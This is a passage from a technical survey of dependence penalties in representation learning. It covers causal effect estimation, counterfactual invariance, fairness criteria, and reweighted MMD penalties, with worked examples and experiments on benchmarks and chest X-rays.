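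No method could choose between these two representations from the data, because the domains do not overlap. When domains do overlap, their distributions do not need to be equal. The diabetes data contain mild and severe patients on both drugs, so with enough patients one can estimate both effects without balancing the groups. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Johansson and colleagues removed some digits from the target data but kept all ten in the source, so the source still covered the target. An adversarial penalty for matching the domains made predictions steadily worse as they removed more digits.

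Weighting can balance the groups without discarding information. In the diabetes data, giving a weight of 5 to each patient on the less usual drug for their severity and 0.56 to everyone else makes both treatment groups half mild and half severe. The distance is then zero even if φ(X) records severity. Johansson and colleagues (2020) add such weights to both the loss and the penalty, and prove that, with overlap and suitable settings, the error approaches the lowest the model class allows as the data grow. Large weights make estimates from small samples noisy, so the method can also learn less extreme weights.

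### Representation-induced confounding bias

*Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of damage that discarding information can do. The first is a loss of heterogeneity. When φ ignores severity, the best possible estimate is the average effect of −1.5 for everyone, instead of −1 for mild cases and −2 for severe ones. This estimate is still correct for the group as a whole. The second is representation-induced confounding bias. The model estimates +1.3, which is 2.8 too high, because treated and untreated patients with the same φ(X) are no longer comparable.

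Discarding some information is harmless. If one clinic stocks the new drug and another doesn't, the choice of clinic may affect the treatment but not blood sugar. Removing it makes the groups more alike without losing anything needed to predict blood sugar. But the penalty applies to confounders in the same way, so only the prediction loss discourages removing severity. Melnychuk and colleagues found that few published methods try to keep φ one-to-one. Two exceptions are DKLITE, which adds a reconstruction loss, and SITE, which preserves similarity between nearby patients.

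The method estimates how large the bias could be. The odds of getting the new drug are 9 to 1 for severe patients, but 1 to 1 if φ ignores severity, so φ has changed the odds by a factor of 9. A formula combines this factor with the observed outcomes to give a range of possible average effects, which is −1.5 to +1.6 for the diabetes data. Because the range includes zero, the method would defer the decision rather than advise against the drug. The range is conservative because it also widens when φ discards harmless information, such as the choice of clinic.

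In their experiments, the amount of damage depended on the data. The table gives the share of cases in which the model recommended the wrong treatment, with the largest representation tested on each benchmark. HC-MNIST uses images of handwritten digits as inputs, and its treatments and outcomes are simulated.

| Penalty | IHDP | HC-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None (TARNet) | 2.9% | 11.0% |
| MMD, α = 0.1 | 2.0% | 11.7% |
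| MMD, α = 0.5 | 2.2% | 12.9% |
| Wasserstein, α = 1 | 1.8% | 31.2% |
| Wasserstein, α = 2 | 2.1% | 31.8% |

Deferring uncertain cases reduced the 31.2% error rate by 11.5 percentage points among the remaining decisions. But with the stronger MMD penalty on IHDP, deferral raised the error rate at four of the five representation sizes.

### When balancing helps

Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*. The prediction loss tends to spread patients out in φ wherever outcomes change quickly, because this makes the outcomes easier to learn. The penalty tends to pull patients together wherever the treatment groups differ. The loss and the penalty are compatible only if outcomes and effects vary little where overlap is poor. Information about the clinic meets this condition, but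 severity doesn't because it strongly affects both the choice of drug and the result. Melnychuk and colleagues consider the condition plausible for only one of the paper's four sets of benchmarks, IHDP, where the penalty had helped.

Their alternative corrects the estimates instead of constraining φ. It first uses X to model the outcomes and the probability of treatment. It then adds a correction to each patient's predicted effect. The correction is the error in predicting the patient's observed outcome, divided by the probability of receiving the drug they took, and its sign is reversed for patients on the standard drug. A final model learns the effects from these corrected values.

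In the diabetes example, suppose the first outcome model omits severity and predicts an effect of +1.3 for everyone, but the treatment probabilities are correct. The corrections then average −2.8, which brings the average effect to its true value of −1.5. If the final model also omits severity, its estimates still won't show how the effect differs between mild and severe cases.

A learned representation is still useful. On 77 benchmark datasets, a final model given TARNet's unbalanced φ(X) improved on TARNet's own effect estimates in 67–69% of runs, compared with 7–19% when it was given the original inputs. The theoretical advantage over balancing applies to large samples, and Melnychuk and colleagues accept that a balancing penalty may do better on small ones if its assumption holds.

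Neither approach deals with confounders missing from X. *Representation Learning Preserving Ignorability and Covariate Matching for Treatment Effects* (Nanavati, Prasad and Shanmugam, 2025) addresses this problem before balancing. Its method requires one known direct cause of the treatment, such as a patient's age if doctors use it to choose the drug. The first step divides the patients into groups E based on this variable, leaves it out of φ, and aims for Y ⊥ E | (V, φ(X)). Under further assumptions about the causal graph, this independence means that conditioning on φ(X) is enough to remove the confounding. Like sufficiency, it constrains the outcome given the representation rather than penalising φ's dependence on V. The second step is CFR with its usual penalty, which could still discard confounders that the first step kept.

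### One penalty for three purposes

The contrastive mixture of posteriors (CoMP) uses a single penalty for fairness, for predicting the effects of treatments and for combining datasets. Foster, Vezér and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Contrastive Mixture of Posteriors for Counterfactual Inference, Data Integration and Fairness*, mainly for data on gene activity. It trains a variational autoencoder whose encoder and decoder both receive V, and penalises dependence between V and the latent variables z. The penalty is the average over a minibatch of

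log (density of z among examples with the same V ÷ density of z among examples with a different V)

The encoder's output distributions supply both densities, so the method needs no kernel or adversary. If an example's z is typical of its own group but rare in the others, the ratio is high and training moves z towards the other groups. Foster and colleagues prove that the expected penalty is an upper bound on a weighted sum of KL divergences between each group and the rest, so an expected penalty of zero would imply independence.

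The meaning of V depends on the task:

- **Fairness.** V is a person's gender in the Adult census data. A classifier could recover gender from z with 67.9% accuracy, where always guessing the majority would give 67.5%. Accuracy at predicting income was 80.5%, compared with 84.9% from the original data.
- **Data integration.** V records whether a sample came from a tumour or from cancer cells grown in a laboratory. A classifier trained on the tumours' z identified the cancer type of the laboratory cells with 57.9% accuracy, against 32.8% without the penalty. Two methods with MMD penalties reached 58.5%, but mixed the two kinds of sample less thoroughly.
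- **Treatment effects.** V records whether a blood cell received interferon, a protein that triggers immune defences. To predict how an untreated cell would have responded, the method encodes it, switches V to "treated" and decodes. CoMP predicted the changes in gene activity better than the other autoencoders.

As in CFR, the decoder receives V as an input, although the encoder is trained to remove it. Even perfect independence between V and the latent variable z does not guarantee correct predictions for individual cells. Suppose z is a single number with a symmetric distribution around zero. Reversing its sign for treated cells alone, and adjusting the decoder to match, leaves the reconstructions and the penalty unchanged. Switching V would then give a cell with a high z the response of a cell with a low z. This is the same kind of ambiguity as the rotation in Locatello and colleagues'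 impossibility theorem. Foster and colleagues prove that the predictions are correct if the decoder is linear and the true latent distribution is not Gaussian and has no such linear symmetries. The decoders in their experiments were not linear.

CoMP's causal model also assumes that z and V are independent in the population. This is true if researchers choose at random which cells to treat, and the penalty then helps the network recover that independence. In the diabetes records, patients with severe diabetes are more likely to get the new drug, so the assumption is false and the penalty pushes the network to discard the severity information needed to compare the two drugs fairly.

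## Which independence follows from how the data came about?

The reason Y and V are associated in the training data determines whether to penalise dependence on V overall or given the label Y. Veitch and colleagues derive the choice from counterfactual invariance, a requirement on individual predictions. The causal graph shows which independence every model that meets this requirement must satisfy.

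### Counterfactual invariance

Let X(v) be the input we would have seen if V had been v and everything V does not affect had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(v)) = f(X(v′)) for every individual case and all values v and v′. The idea comes from stress tests, in which a tester edits an irrelevant part of the input and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, the predicted sentiment of a restaurant review should not change when "Mexican" is replaced with "Indian". When V is a protected attribute, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness.

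Training data contain only one version of each input, so they can't show directly whether a predictor is invariant. Veitch and colleagues get around this by dividing the input into three parts. The first, X\*, is the part that V does not affect, as in the X-ray graph. The second depends on V but has no causal link to Y. The third, the mixed part, depends on V and has a causal link to Y. Suppose Y is the star rating in a film review and V is the film's genre. General praise belongs to X\*, and words that only reveal the genre belong to the second part. An actor's name belongs to the mixed part if the actor tends to make good comedies and bad films of other kinds.

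A predictor f is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on X\*, so any independence between X\* and V also holds between f(X) and V for every invariant predictor.

### Deriving the three cases

Anti-causal data follow the X-ray graph. In this graph, X\* ⊥ V | Y holds whether the dashed line stands for a common cause or for selection. The mixed part is a common effect of Y and V, so the only path it adds is already closed. Every invariant predictor therefore satisfies f(X) ⊥ V | Y.

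In causal data, X\* affects the label Y. If Y and V have a common cause U and there is no selection, the path between X\* and V is X\* → Y ← U → V. This path is closed because Y is a common effect of X\* and U, so f(X) ⊥ V. Conditioning on Y would open the path.

If the association instead comes from selection, the path is X\* → Y → inclusion ← V. This path is open because the dataset contains only included cases. Conditioning on Y closes it but opens another path through the mixed part, X\* → Y ← mixed part ← V. So f(X) ⊥ V | Y requires the association between Y and V to be purely spurious, which means that, given V, X\* carries all the input's information about Y. If causal data have both a common cause and selection, neither independence follows.

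Consider predicting which product reviews readers will find helpful, with positive sentiment as V. Half of all reviews are detailed, whatever their sentiment, and a simple rule flags every detailed review as helpful. The rule is counterfactually invariant because sentiment does not affect detail. The association between helpfulness and sentiment could arise in two ways:

- **Common cause.** Half the reviews are of books and half of clothing. Book reviews are positive 80% of the time and clothing reviews 20%. Readers find 90% of detailed and 50% of brief book reviews helpful, compared with 50% and 10% for clothing.
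- **Selection.** Readers find 80% of detailed and 20% of brief reviews helpful, and half of each kind are positive. The dataset includes all helpful positive reviews and all unhelpful negative ones, but only a quarter of the rest.

The rule then flags these shares of reviews:

| Source of the association | All positive | All negative | Helpful and positive | Helpful and negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
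| Common cause | 50% | 50% | 66% | 76% |
| Selection | 68% | 32% | 80% | 80% |

An unconditional penalty would penalise the rule only in the second dataset, and a conditional penalty only in the first.

These derivations assume that X\* and V have no common cause of their own. If they have one, Veitch and colleagues warn that the penalty will remove more information than necessary.

### Independence does not guarantee invariance

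The argument so far derives independence from invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023) generalise it in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proving that an invariant prediction is independent of V given any set of variables sufficient to adjust for confounding between V and the prediction. But they also prove that no set of independences limits how often a yes-or-no prediction would change if V changed.

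Equal flag rates for women and men do not determine whether changing a person's sex would change the model's prediction. If a model flags 30% of each sex, the same 30% of people might be flagged whatever their sex, which would make the model invariant. Or 30% of people might be flagged only as women, another 30% only as men, and the rest never, so changing their sex would change the prediction for 60% of people. Both possibilities, and every mixture of them, produce the same data. If the model flagged half of each sex, the share of people whose prediction would change could be anything from 0% to 100%.

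Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which arises because independence constrains groups while invariance concerns individuals. They add that a prediction can look independent of V and still be affected by it if the training data lack some values of V, or if the graph omits a common cause of V and X.

Exact invariance may also be impossible. Fawkes and Evans prove that when all variables are discrete, in almost every causal model a predictor is invariant only if it uses no variable affected by V. If V affects every input variable, only constant predictors remain. As an example of an exception, suppose the input is a number that would be 0 or 1 if V were 0, and V = 1 adds 2 to it. Whether the number is odd does not depend on V, so a predictor can use its parity and still be invariant. But if V = 1 occasionally added 1 instead of 2, only constant predictors would be invariant in every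 case.

Makar and D'Amour assume such an exception, namely that a model could recover X\* exactly from the X-ray. If such exceptions were rare, the odd-or-even rule would still give the same answer in nearly every case, so the theorem is less damaging in practice than it sounds. The theorem still means that one has to test for approximate invariance rather than infer it from a low penalty.

### Testing matched and mismatched penalties

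Veitch and colleagues ran such tests by fine-tuning BERT, then a standard language model, with either an unconditional or a conditional MMD penalty on its predictions.

They first added an artificial nuisance attribute, V, to Amazon clothing reviews, with Y indicating whether the star rating was high. They set V by a coin toss for each review and attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", depending on V. They then resampled the reviews so that V equalled Y only 30% of the time, which made the suffix useful for predicting Y. Swapping the suffixes gave the exact counterfactual version of each review.

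These data are anti-causal because the reviewer writes the text to explain the score, so the conditional penalty is the one that matches them. With that penalty, swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels, and accuracy on data like the training data hardly fell. With the unconditional penalty, the swap changed at least 2.8% of predicted labels, and accuracy fell greatly when the penalty was strong enough to make the model robust.

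For a more natural test, they used the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment, V. The causal task was to predict whether readers had found a review helpful. The anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", since the kind of product affects what people write about it. To approximate counterfactuals, they replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa.

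The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to these swaps in both tasks. On the anti-causal data, the unconditional penalty made predictions more sensitive than ordinary training did. The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the association between sentiment and the label changed. Without a penalty, the helpfulness model did worse than chance once sentiment and helpfulness agreed 80% of the time, up from 30% in training.

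Swapping adjectives is a limited test because sentiment affects much more than adjectives. The causal data also differ slightly from the theorem's second case, in which V and the label Y share a cause. Veitch and colleagues created the association by requiring a different number of helpful votes for positive and negative reviews, so V affected Y directly. The expected independence is the same because Y is still a common effect of X\* and V.

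The last experiment used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions are much more common among pairs whose second sentence contains a negation such as "not", so V was the presence of a negation. The task is anti-causal because the annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation and only slightly reduced overall accuracy. The unconditional penalty did not improve on ordinary training.

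### Choosing penalties for several attributes

A dataset can have several nuisance attributes, each related to the label in its own way. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, handle this with a method called Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). The user specifies how each attribute is related to the label, and the method adds the corresponding MMD penalty. When X\* affects the label, the options are:

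| Relation between V and Y | Independence that X\* satisfies |
|---|---|
| None | Both X\* ⊥ V and X\* ⊥ V \| Y |
| Y affects V | X\* ⊥ V \| Y |
| Common cause | X\* ⊥ V |
| Selection | X\* ⊥ V \| Y |

No row of this table works for all datasets, because a common cause requires the unconditional penalty and selection requires the conditional one. Kaur and colleagues prove this more generally, and suggest that this explains why methods with a fixed penalty do well on some benchmarks and badly on others.

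The data may also come from several sources, such as hospitals, whose cases differ in ways that matter for the label. X\* is then associated with the source, and only independences that also condition on the source remain valid. Kaur and colleagues tested this on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys, where the task was to recognise the type of toy and V was the lighting. Each source contained different toys. Accuracy on a new source was:

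| Penalty on dependence on lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| Unconditional | 72.7% |
| Given the source | 76.2% |
| Given the label | 79.7% |
| Given the label and the source | 85.4% |

Even the wrong penalties helped when their weight was well chosen, but larger weights reduced accuracy to below 40%. On coloured handwritten digits, where the sources contained similar digits, conditioning on the source made little difference (70.4% against 69.7%). Kaur and colleagues chose the settings using validation data that resembled the test data, so these figures are better than a user could expect without such data.

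It is easy to check whether an attribute is associated with the label. However, the data can be used to determine whether the association comes from a common cause or from selection only under special conditions, so the user usually has to know how the dataset was put together. Even the right penalties are necessary but not sufficient, because they cannot remove the influence of attributes that nobody recorded.

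### Measurement error and selection in fairness

The results so far lead to demographic parity or equalised odds. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, add sufficiency. They consider three kinds of bias in causal data:

| Bias | Example | Path | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects which crimes lead to prosecution, but not who commits them | X\* → true label → recorded label ← V | Demographic parity |
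| Selection on the label | Disease and socioeconomic status affect who has laboratory tests | X\* → Y → inclusion ← V | Equalised odds |
| Selection on predictors | Financial history and a protected attribute affect who borrows from a bank | Y ← X\* → inclusion ← V | Sufficiency |

With measurement error, the recorded label is a common effect of the true label and V, so the path between X\* and V is closed and X\* ⊥ V. Selection on the label is the third case of Veitch and colleagues' theorem. With selection on predictors, conditioning on X\* closes the path between Y and V, so Y ⊥ V | X\*. This gives sufficiency if the prediction retains all the information in X\* about Y, as the true probability of Y given X\* does. A constant prediction is counterfactually fair but retains none of this information, so it violates sufficiency whenever Y and V are associated.

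Anthis and Veitch state the stronger result that, in each situation, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it meets the matching criterion. They assume that the association between Y and V is purely spurious and that nothing in the graph affects V. Their proof also requires faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, and never because effects happen to cancel.

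Faithfulness is a strong assumption here. The rule that flags every woman and no man satisfies sufficiency, yet changing a patient's sex would always change the prediction. Only faithfulness excludes this rule. A dependence penalty also encourages exact cancellation, because a model can lower the penalty by balancing one effect of V against another. Faithfulness is therefore least safe to assume for models trained with such a penalty.

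To check the correspondence, Anthis and Veitch added an artificial protected attribute to the Adult census data and introduced each bias in turn. They built a counterfactually fair predictor by averaging an ordinary model's predictions for V = 0 and V = 1, weighted by the size of each group. The absolute gaps between the groups were:

| Bias | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
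| Measurement error | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.816 |
| Selection on the label | 0.132 | 0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection on predictors | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

The matching gap was close to zero each time. This supports the claim that counterfactual fairness implies the group criterion, but the experiment did not test the converse, which anyone who trains with a penalty relies on.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

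Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are almost equivalent. They start from the usual way to build a counterfactually fair predictor, which is to estimate hidden characteristics that V does not affect, such as a law student's knowledge, and predict from those. If these characteristics are independent of V, the predictions are too, so counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity.

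For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity and define a new causal model in which its output is the hidden characteristic. A second predictor repeats that output. This second predictor is counterfactually fair in the new model because V has no effect on the hidden characteristic there. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they are free to choose the causal model, and that parity need not imply counterfactual fairness once the model is fixed.

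Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects that labelling a quantity computed from the data as a cause does not make it a real cause. Suppose exam scores are normally distributed with an average of 60 in one group and 70 in the other, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. Subtracting the group average from each student's score and dividing by 10 gives a prediction that satisfies parity. A student from the first group who scores 80 gets a prediction of +2.

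Whether this prediction is counterfactually fair depends on what the student would have scored as a member of the other group. If everyone in the student's group would have scored 10 points more in the other group, this student would have scored 90 and the prediction would still be +2. If the two scores are unrelated, the expected score is 70 and the expected prediction is 0. We never observe both scores for one person, so the data are the same in both cases. Even if we could assign people to groups at random, we could not tell which case is true.

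The first half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument also assumes that the hidden characteristics are independent of V. Selection can make this assumption false. In the skewed X-ray data, a perfect diagnosis uses only features that sex does not affect, so it is counterfactually invariant, but it violates parity. Kusner and colleagues' original paper, *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), had already given conditions under which counterfactual fairness leads to parity. Silva, one of its authors, concedes that the passage giving these conditions did not clearly distinguish the standard definition of parity from a variant.

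Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple methods for parity beat three existing methods for counterfactual fairness on law-school data, in fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva replies that such a comparison is weak evidence about the definition of counterfactual fairness if the causal models behind the methods are wrong. Silva's objections succeed against the claim that parity and counterfactual fairness are equivalent, and they apply equally to anyone who trains a model with a parity penalty and reports that it is counterfactually fair.

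### Counterfactuals about race

A more basic objection is that some counterfactuals may not make sense. Anthis and Veitch give the example of Bob, a Black defendant whom a judge or an algorithm has rated as high risk. They ask whether Bob would have had the same parents, school and neighbourhood if he had been white, but do not answer.

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that the problem is more basic than choosing between such scenarios. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experiments can change signs of race, as Murphy does in the comedy sketch of the title when he puts on white make-up to see how people treat a white man. But race, Kohler-Hausmann objects, consists of social relations and their history, including slavery, segregation and unequal opportunities, and not just of skin colour or names. These relations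 also shape what a person's other characteristics mean to others, so no two people are identical in every relevant respect except race. On this view, calling an act discriminatory also requires a moral theory of what is fair, which no measured effect can replace.

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) points to experiments that send employers similar CVs with stereotypically Black or white names. In a well-known study of this kind, CVs with white names received 50% more callbacks. These experiments change a signal of race rather than race itself, and can reveal discrimination even if race is socially constructed. Weinberger accepts that deciding what counts as a signal of race takes social and moral judgement.

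Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) examine the related and widespread view that defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. This definition fits an employer reading a CV better than it fits the effects of race on the applicant's schooling long before.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, defend causal models of race itself. They compare race to a colour such as red, which exists only as particular shades. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is red, even though nobody can make an object red without giving it some shade. Similarly, changing someone's race in a causal model means changing some of the lower-level characteristics and relations that constitute race. The modeller must state which ones, and others can challenge that choice on moral or factual grounds.

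This dispute matters for dependence penalties because the definition of X\* relies on the same choice. If a person's neighbourhood is part of race or an effect of it, an invariant model cannot use it; otherwise it can. The objection has little force when V is the background of a photograph or a suffix on the word "the", since the counterfactual version is easy to specify. A penalty on recorded race can still be computed, but the objection casts doubt on the claim that a low penalty shows how the model would have treated the same person as a member of another race.

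### A guarantee without counterfactuals

Makar and D'Amour cite Kohler-Hausmann's objection as a reason to work with risk invariance, which involves only populations that could occur. A model is risk invariant if its expected loss is the same across populations that differ only in how V is associated with Y. In the X-ray example, these populations have the same share of ill patients and the same process generating the images, but the proportions of women among the ill and among the healthy can each take any value.

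They prove that equalised odds implies risk invariance in anti-causal data. Let R(v, y) be the average loss for patients with V = v and Y = y. The expected loss in any of these populations is the sum, over y = 0 and y = 1, of

P(Y = y) × [P(V = 1 | Y = y) × R(1, y) + P(V = 0 | Y = y) × R(0, y)]

Only the two probabilities inside the brackets differ between populations. The values of R stay the same because sex and disease generate the image in the same way everywhere. Under equalised odds, predictions for ill women and ill men have the same distribution, so R(1, 1) = R(0, 1), and likewise R(1, 0) = R(0, 0) for healthy patients. Each bracket is then a weighted average of two equal numbers, so changing the weights does not change the result.

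The rules from earlier sections illustrate this. The table gives their error rates when women make up 90%, 50% or 10% of the ill, and men make up the same share of the healthy:

| Rule | 90% (training) | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, whatever their sex | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Flag every woman | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Flag 30% of each sex in training | 34% | 19% | 4% |

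The first rule satisfies equalised odds and has the same error rate in every population. The last rule satisfies demographic parity in training, but its error rate depends heavily on the population, although here it happens to fall.

The converse does not generally hold, because risk invariance, like fair empirical risk minimisation, requires only that the average losses match within each diagnosis.

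Makar and D'Amour also show that if X\* contains all the information in the image that comes from the disease, the best risk-invariant predictor is the probability of disease given X\*. In the unconfounded distribution P°, sex provides no information about disease, so no predictor based on the image has a lower expected loss there. The predictor depends only on X\*, so it satisfies equalised odds and therefore has the same loss in every population. A risk-invariant predictor with a lower loss in any population would also have a lower loss in P°, which is impossible.

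This predictor cannot satisfy demographic parity if women and men have different rates of disease. As with the flagging rates on the X-ray table, equalised odds and parity can then both hold only if ill and healthy patients have the same average score. Requiring parity on the training data therefore rules out the best risk-invariant predictor, a conflict that also appeared in Makar and D'Amour's chest X-ray experiments. In P°, women and men are equally likely to be ill, so the same predictor satisfies both criteria.

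## What does reweighting the data before penalising achieve?

When Y and V are associated in anti-causal data such as the X-rays, an unconditional penalty counts against even a perfect diagnosis. Conditioning the penalty on the label avoids this. Makar and colleagues instead weight the training examples so that Y and V become independent, then apply an unconditional penalty to the weighted data.

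### Weights that remove the association

Makar and colleagues rely on the assumptions behind the X-ray graph, including that a model can recover X\* from the image. Because sex and disease produce images in the same way in every population, changing how common the four combinations of Y and V are is enough to turn the training population into the unconfounded distribution P°. The weight for an example with Y = y and V = v is

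u(y, v) = P(Y = y) × P(V = v) / P(Y = y, V = v)

On the X-ray table this gives:

| | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with pneumonia | 270 | 0.38 | 102 |
| Men with pneumonia | 30 | 6.6 | 198 |
| Healthy women | 70 | 3.4 | 238 |
| Healthy men | 630 | 0.73 | 462 |

The weighted data still contain 300 ill patients and 340 women, but now 30% of each sex is ill. The rule that flags every woman was wrong for 10% of the original patients. On the weighted data it is wrong for 44%, which is worse than declaring everyone healthy (30%).

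Weighting requires overlap. If the training data contained no healthy women at all, no weight could bring them back.

It also makes estimates noisier, because a few patients now count for a lot. The effective sample size measures this cost:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size for the 1,000 X-rays is about 401, so an average over the weighted data is roughly as noisy as an average over 401 equally weighted X-rays.

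### The weighted loss and penalty

The full training objective is

average of u × ℓ(f(X), Y) + α × weighted MMD² between the groups' φ(X)

The weighted MMD² first rescales the weights to sum to one within each sex, then counts each pair of patients in proportion to the product of their rescaled weights.

Makar and colleagues argue that the weights and the penalty are both needed. With unlimited data, the weights alone would stop the model from using the shortcut, but on a finite sample they make training noisy. The penalty reduces the noise by ruling out models that depend on V.

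The weighted penalty also avoids splitting each minibatch by label, which in the earlier example left about 2 ill men to compare with 17 ill women. After weighting, the 22 women and 42 men in an average minibatch of 64 X-rays have effective sample sizes of about 9 and 17. By the earlier formula for the small-sample bias of MMD², the weighted estimate has about a fifth of the bias of the split one. The weighted penalty still depends on the rare groups, however. If a minibatch has no ill men, the penalty compares a mix of ill and healthy women with only healthy men.

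### A limit on the loss in shifted populations

Suppose the MMD between women's and men's representations in P° is at most τ. Makar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model's loss in any population that differs from P° only in how V is associated with Y exceeds its loss in P° by at most 2τ.

As before, the average losses R(v, y) for each combination of sex and diagnosis are the same in every such population, so

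loss in the shifted population − loss in P° = Σ over y of β(y) × P(Y = y) × [R(0, y) − R(1, y)]

Here β(y) is the change in the share of men among patients with Y = y, so it lies between −1 and 1. We still need to bound the gap between the sexes for each diagnosis.

An MMD of at most τ means that no function of φ(X) in the kernel's class has averages for women and men that differ by more than τ. If φ(X) determines Y, some function of φ(X) equals the loss for ill patients and zero for healthy ones. Its averages for women and men differ by P(Y = 1) times the gap among the ill, so that product is at most τ if the kernel's class contains the function. The same holds for healthy patients, and the two terms add up to at most 2τ.

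The condition that φ(X) determines Y is essential. Suppose half the patients are ill and half are women, with no association between the two, and φ(X) is simply the model's yes-or-no answer:

| | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | All flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Men | 40% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

The model flags half of each sex, so the MMD is zero, and the bound would limit the error rate to 40% in every shifted population. But the error rate would be 56% if 90% of both ill and healthy patients were men. The model also violates equalised odds. The MMD doesn't detect this because φ(X) doesn't show whether a flagged patient is ill, so the loss among ill patients alone is not a function of φ(X).

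Training would normally avoid such a poor model, since reversing its answers for men would make it more accurate. A more plausible model flags 90% of ill and 10% of healthy women, but 70% of ill and 30% of healthy men. It also flags half of each sex, but its error rate is three times as high for men. Makar and D'Amour acknowledge that independence in P° does not imply equalised odds. They argue that the weighted penalty helps training find the best risk-invariant predictor, which satisfies both conditions.

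In practice, φ(X) rarely determines Y exactly. In the bird experiments below, Makar and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels at random, so no representation of the image could determine all of them. Their result gives no bound when the condition holds only approximately.

### Learning from fewer examples

A model's loss on its training data usually underestimates its loss on new data from P°. Makar and colleagues analyse this second gap for linear models, where φ(x) = w · x and a sigmoid function turns this into a probability. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best model in a class can fit random labels. A class with lower complexity can overfit less.

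Let Δ be the difference between the two groups' average inputs in P°. For the bird photographs, this is roughly the difference between an average water scene and an average land scene. If the MMD is at most τ, the groups' average scores can differ by at most τ, so the part of w that points along Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖. The upper bounds on complexity are then:

| Model class | Upper bound |
|---|---|
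| Limit on the length of w only | A × √(B∥² + B⊥²) / √n |
| Limits on the length of w and on the MMD | (A × B∥ + τ × B⊥/‖Δ‖) / √n |

A is the maximum length of w, and n is the number of examples. B⊥ is the maximum size of an input's component along Δ, and B∥ is the maximum size of what remains.

If A = 1, B∥ = 3, B⊥ = 4 and ‖Δ‖ = 4, the first bound is 5/√n and the second is (3 + τ)/√n. At τ = 0 the second bound falls to 3/√n, so 36 examples with the penalty give the same bound as 100 without it. When τ is above 2, the second bound is looser than the first. Both are upper bounds, so their ratio does not measure how much data the penalty saves.

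The best risk-invariant predictor is independent of V in P°, so even a limit of τ = 0 does not exclude it. The penalty can therefore help even when Y and V were never associated. It can help most when V strongly and consistently affects the input, as when the background fills most of a photograph.

When the data need weights, the added noise makes the bound looser. The bound's main term depends on the effective sample size, which is n divided by the average squared weight. For the X-ray table, that is 1,000/2.49, or 401.

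### Why an unweighted penalty is biased

As the flagging rates showed earlier, a score that satisfies equalised odds on the original X-ray data can have the same average for women and men only if it doesn't distinguish ill from healthy patients. An unweighted penalty on the gap between these averages therefore also penalises diagnosing pneumonia, and weighting the data removes this conflict.

Makar and colleagues state this result for linear models as Proposition A6. When Y and V are associated and the data are unweighted, the best risk-invariant predictor has an MMD above zero. Limiting the MMD to less than that value makes the model less dependent on V only by introducing bias. Their proof treats two vectors as parallel, which they may not be when the input has more than two dimensions, but the argument from flagging rates gives the same conclusion for any score that distinguishes the ill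 from the healthy.

### Birds on two backgrounds

In their first experiment, Makar and colleagues made their own version of the bird photographs, with gulls as the waterbirds and warblers as the landbirds. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 20 different splits of the data. In one setting, the type of bird and the background were unrelated. In the other, 90% of the birds on water were gulls and 90% of those on land were warblers. They tested each model on populations with other proportions.

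When bird and background were unrelated in training, all the models were robust to changes in the proportions, but those with an unconditional MMD penalty had the highest AUROC throughout. The theory predicts that the penalty helps even when there is no association to remove. But the main experiment used only backgrounds that were clearly water or clearly land. With the full set of backgrounds, which included ponds that mostly reflected trees, no method was clearly best.

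When bird and background were associated in training, the weighted penalty did best, especially on populations very unlike the training data. An unweighted penalty also made the model fairly robust, but its performance was low, as Proposition A6 would suggest. Among the methods without an MMD penalty, a network trained on the weighted loss alone did best.

The sliced penalty fits the causal graph equally well, so it should have matched the weighted penalty in large samples. But it did worse in both settings, and the difference was largest with small minibatches. With 16 images per minibatch, the weighted penalty was far more accurate.

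### The chest X-ray results

For the second experiment, Makar and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, another image network, on five different splits of the skewed X-ray data. They tested it on data with the same skew as the training set ("no shift") and on data in which half of each sex had pneumonia ("shift"). The table gives the average AUROC, with standard errors in brackets:

| Method | Shift | No shift |
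|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss and weighted MMD | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |
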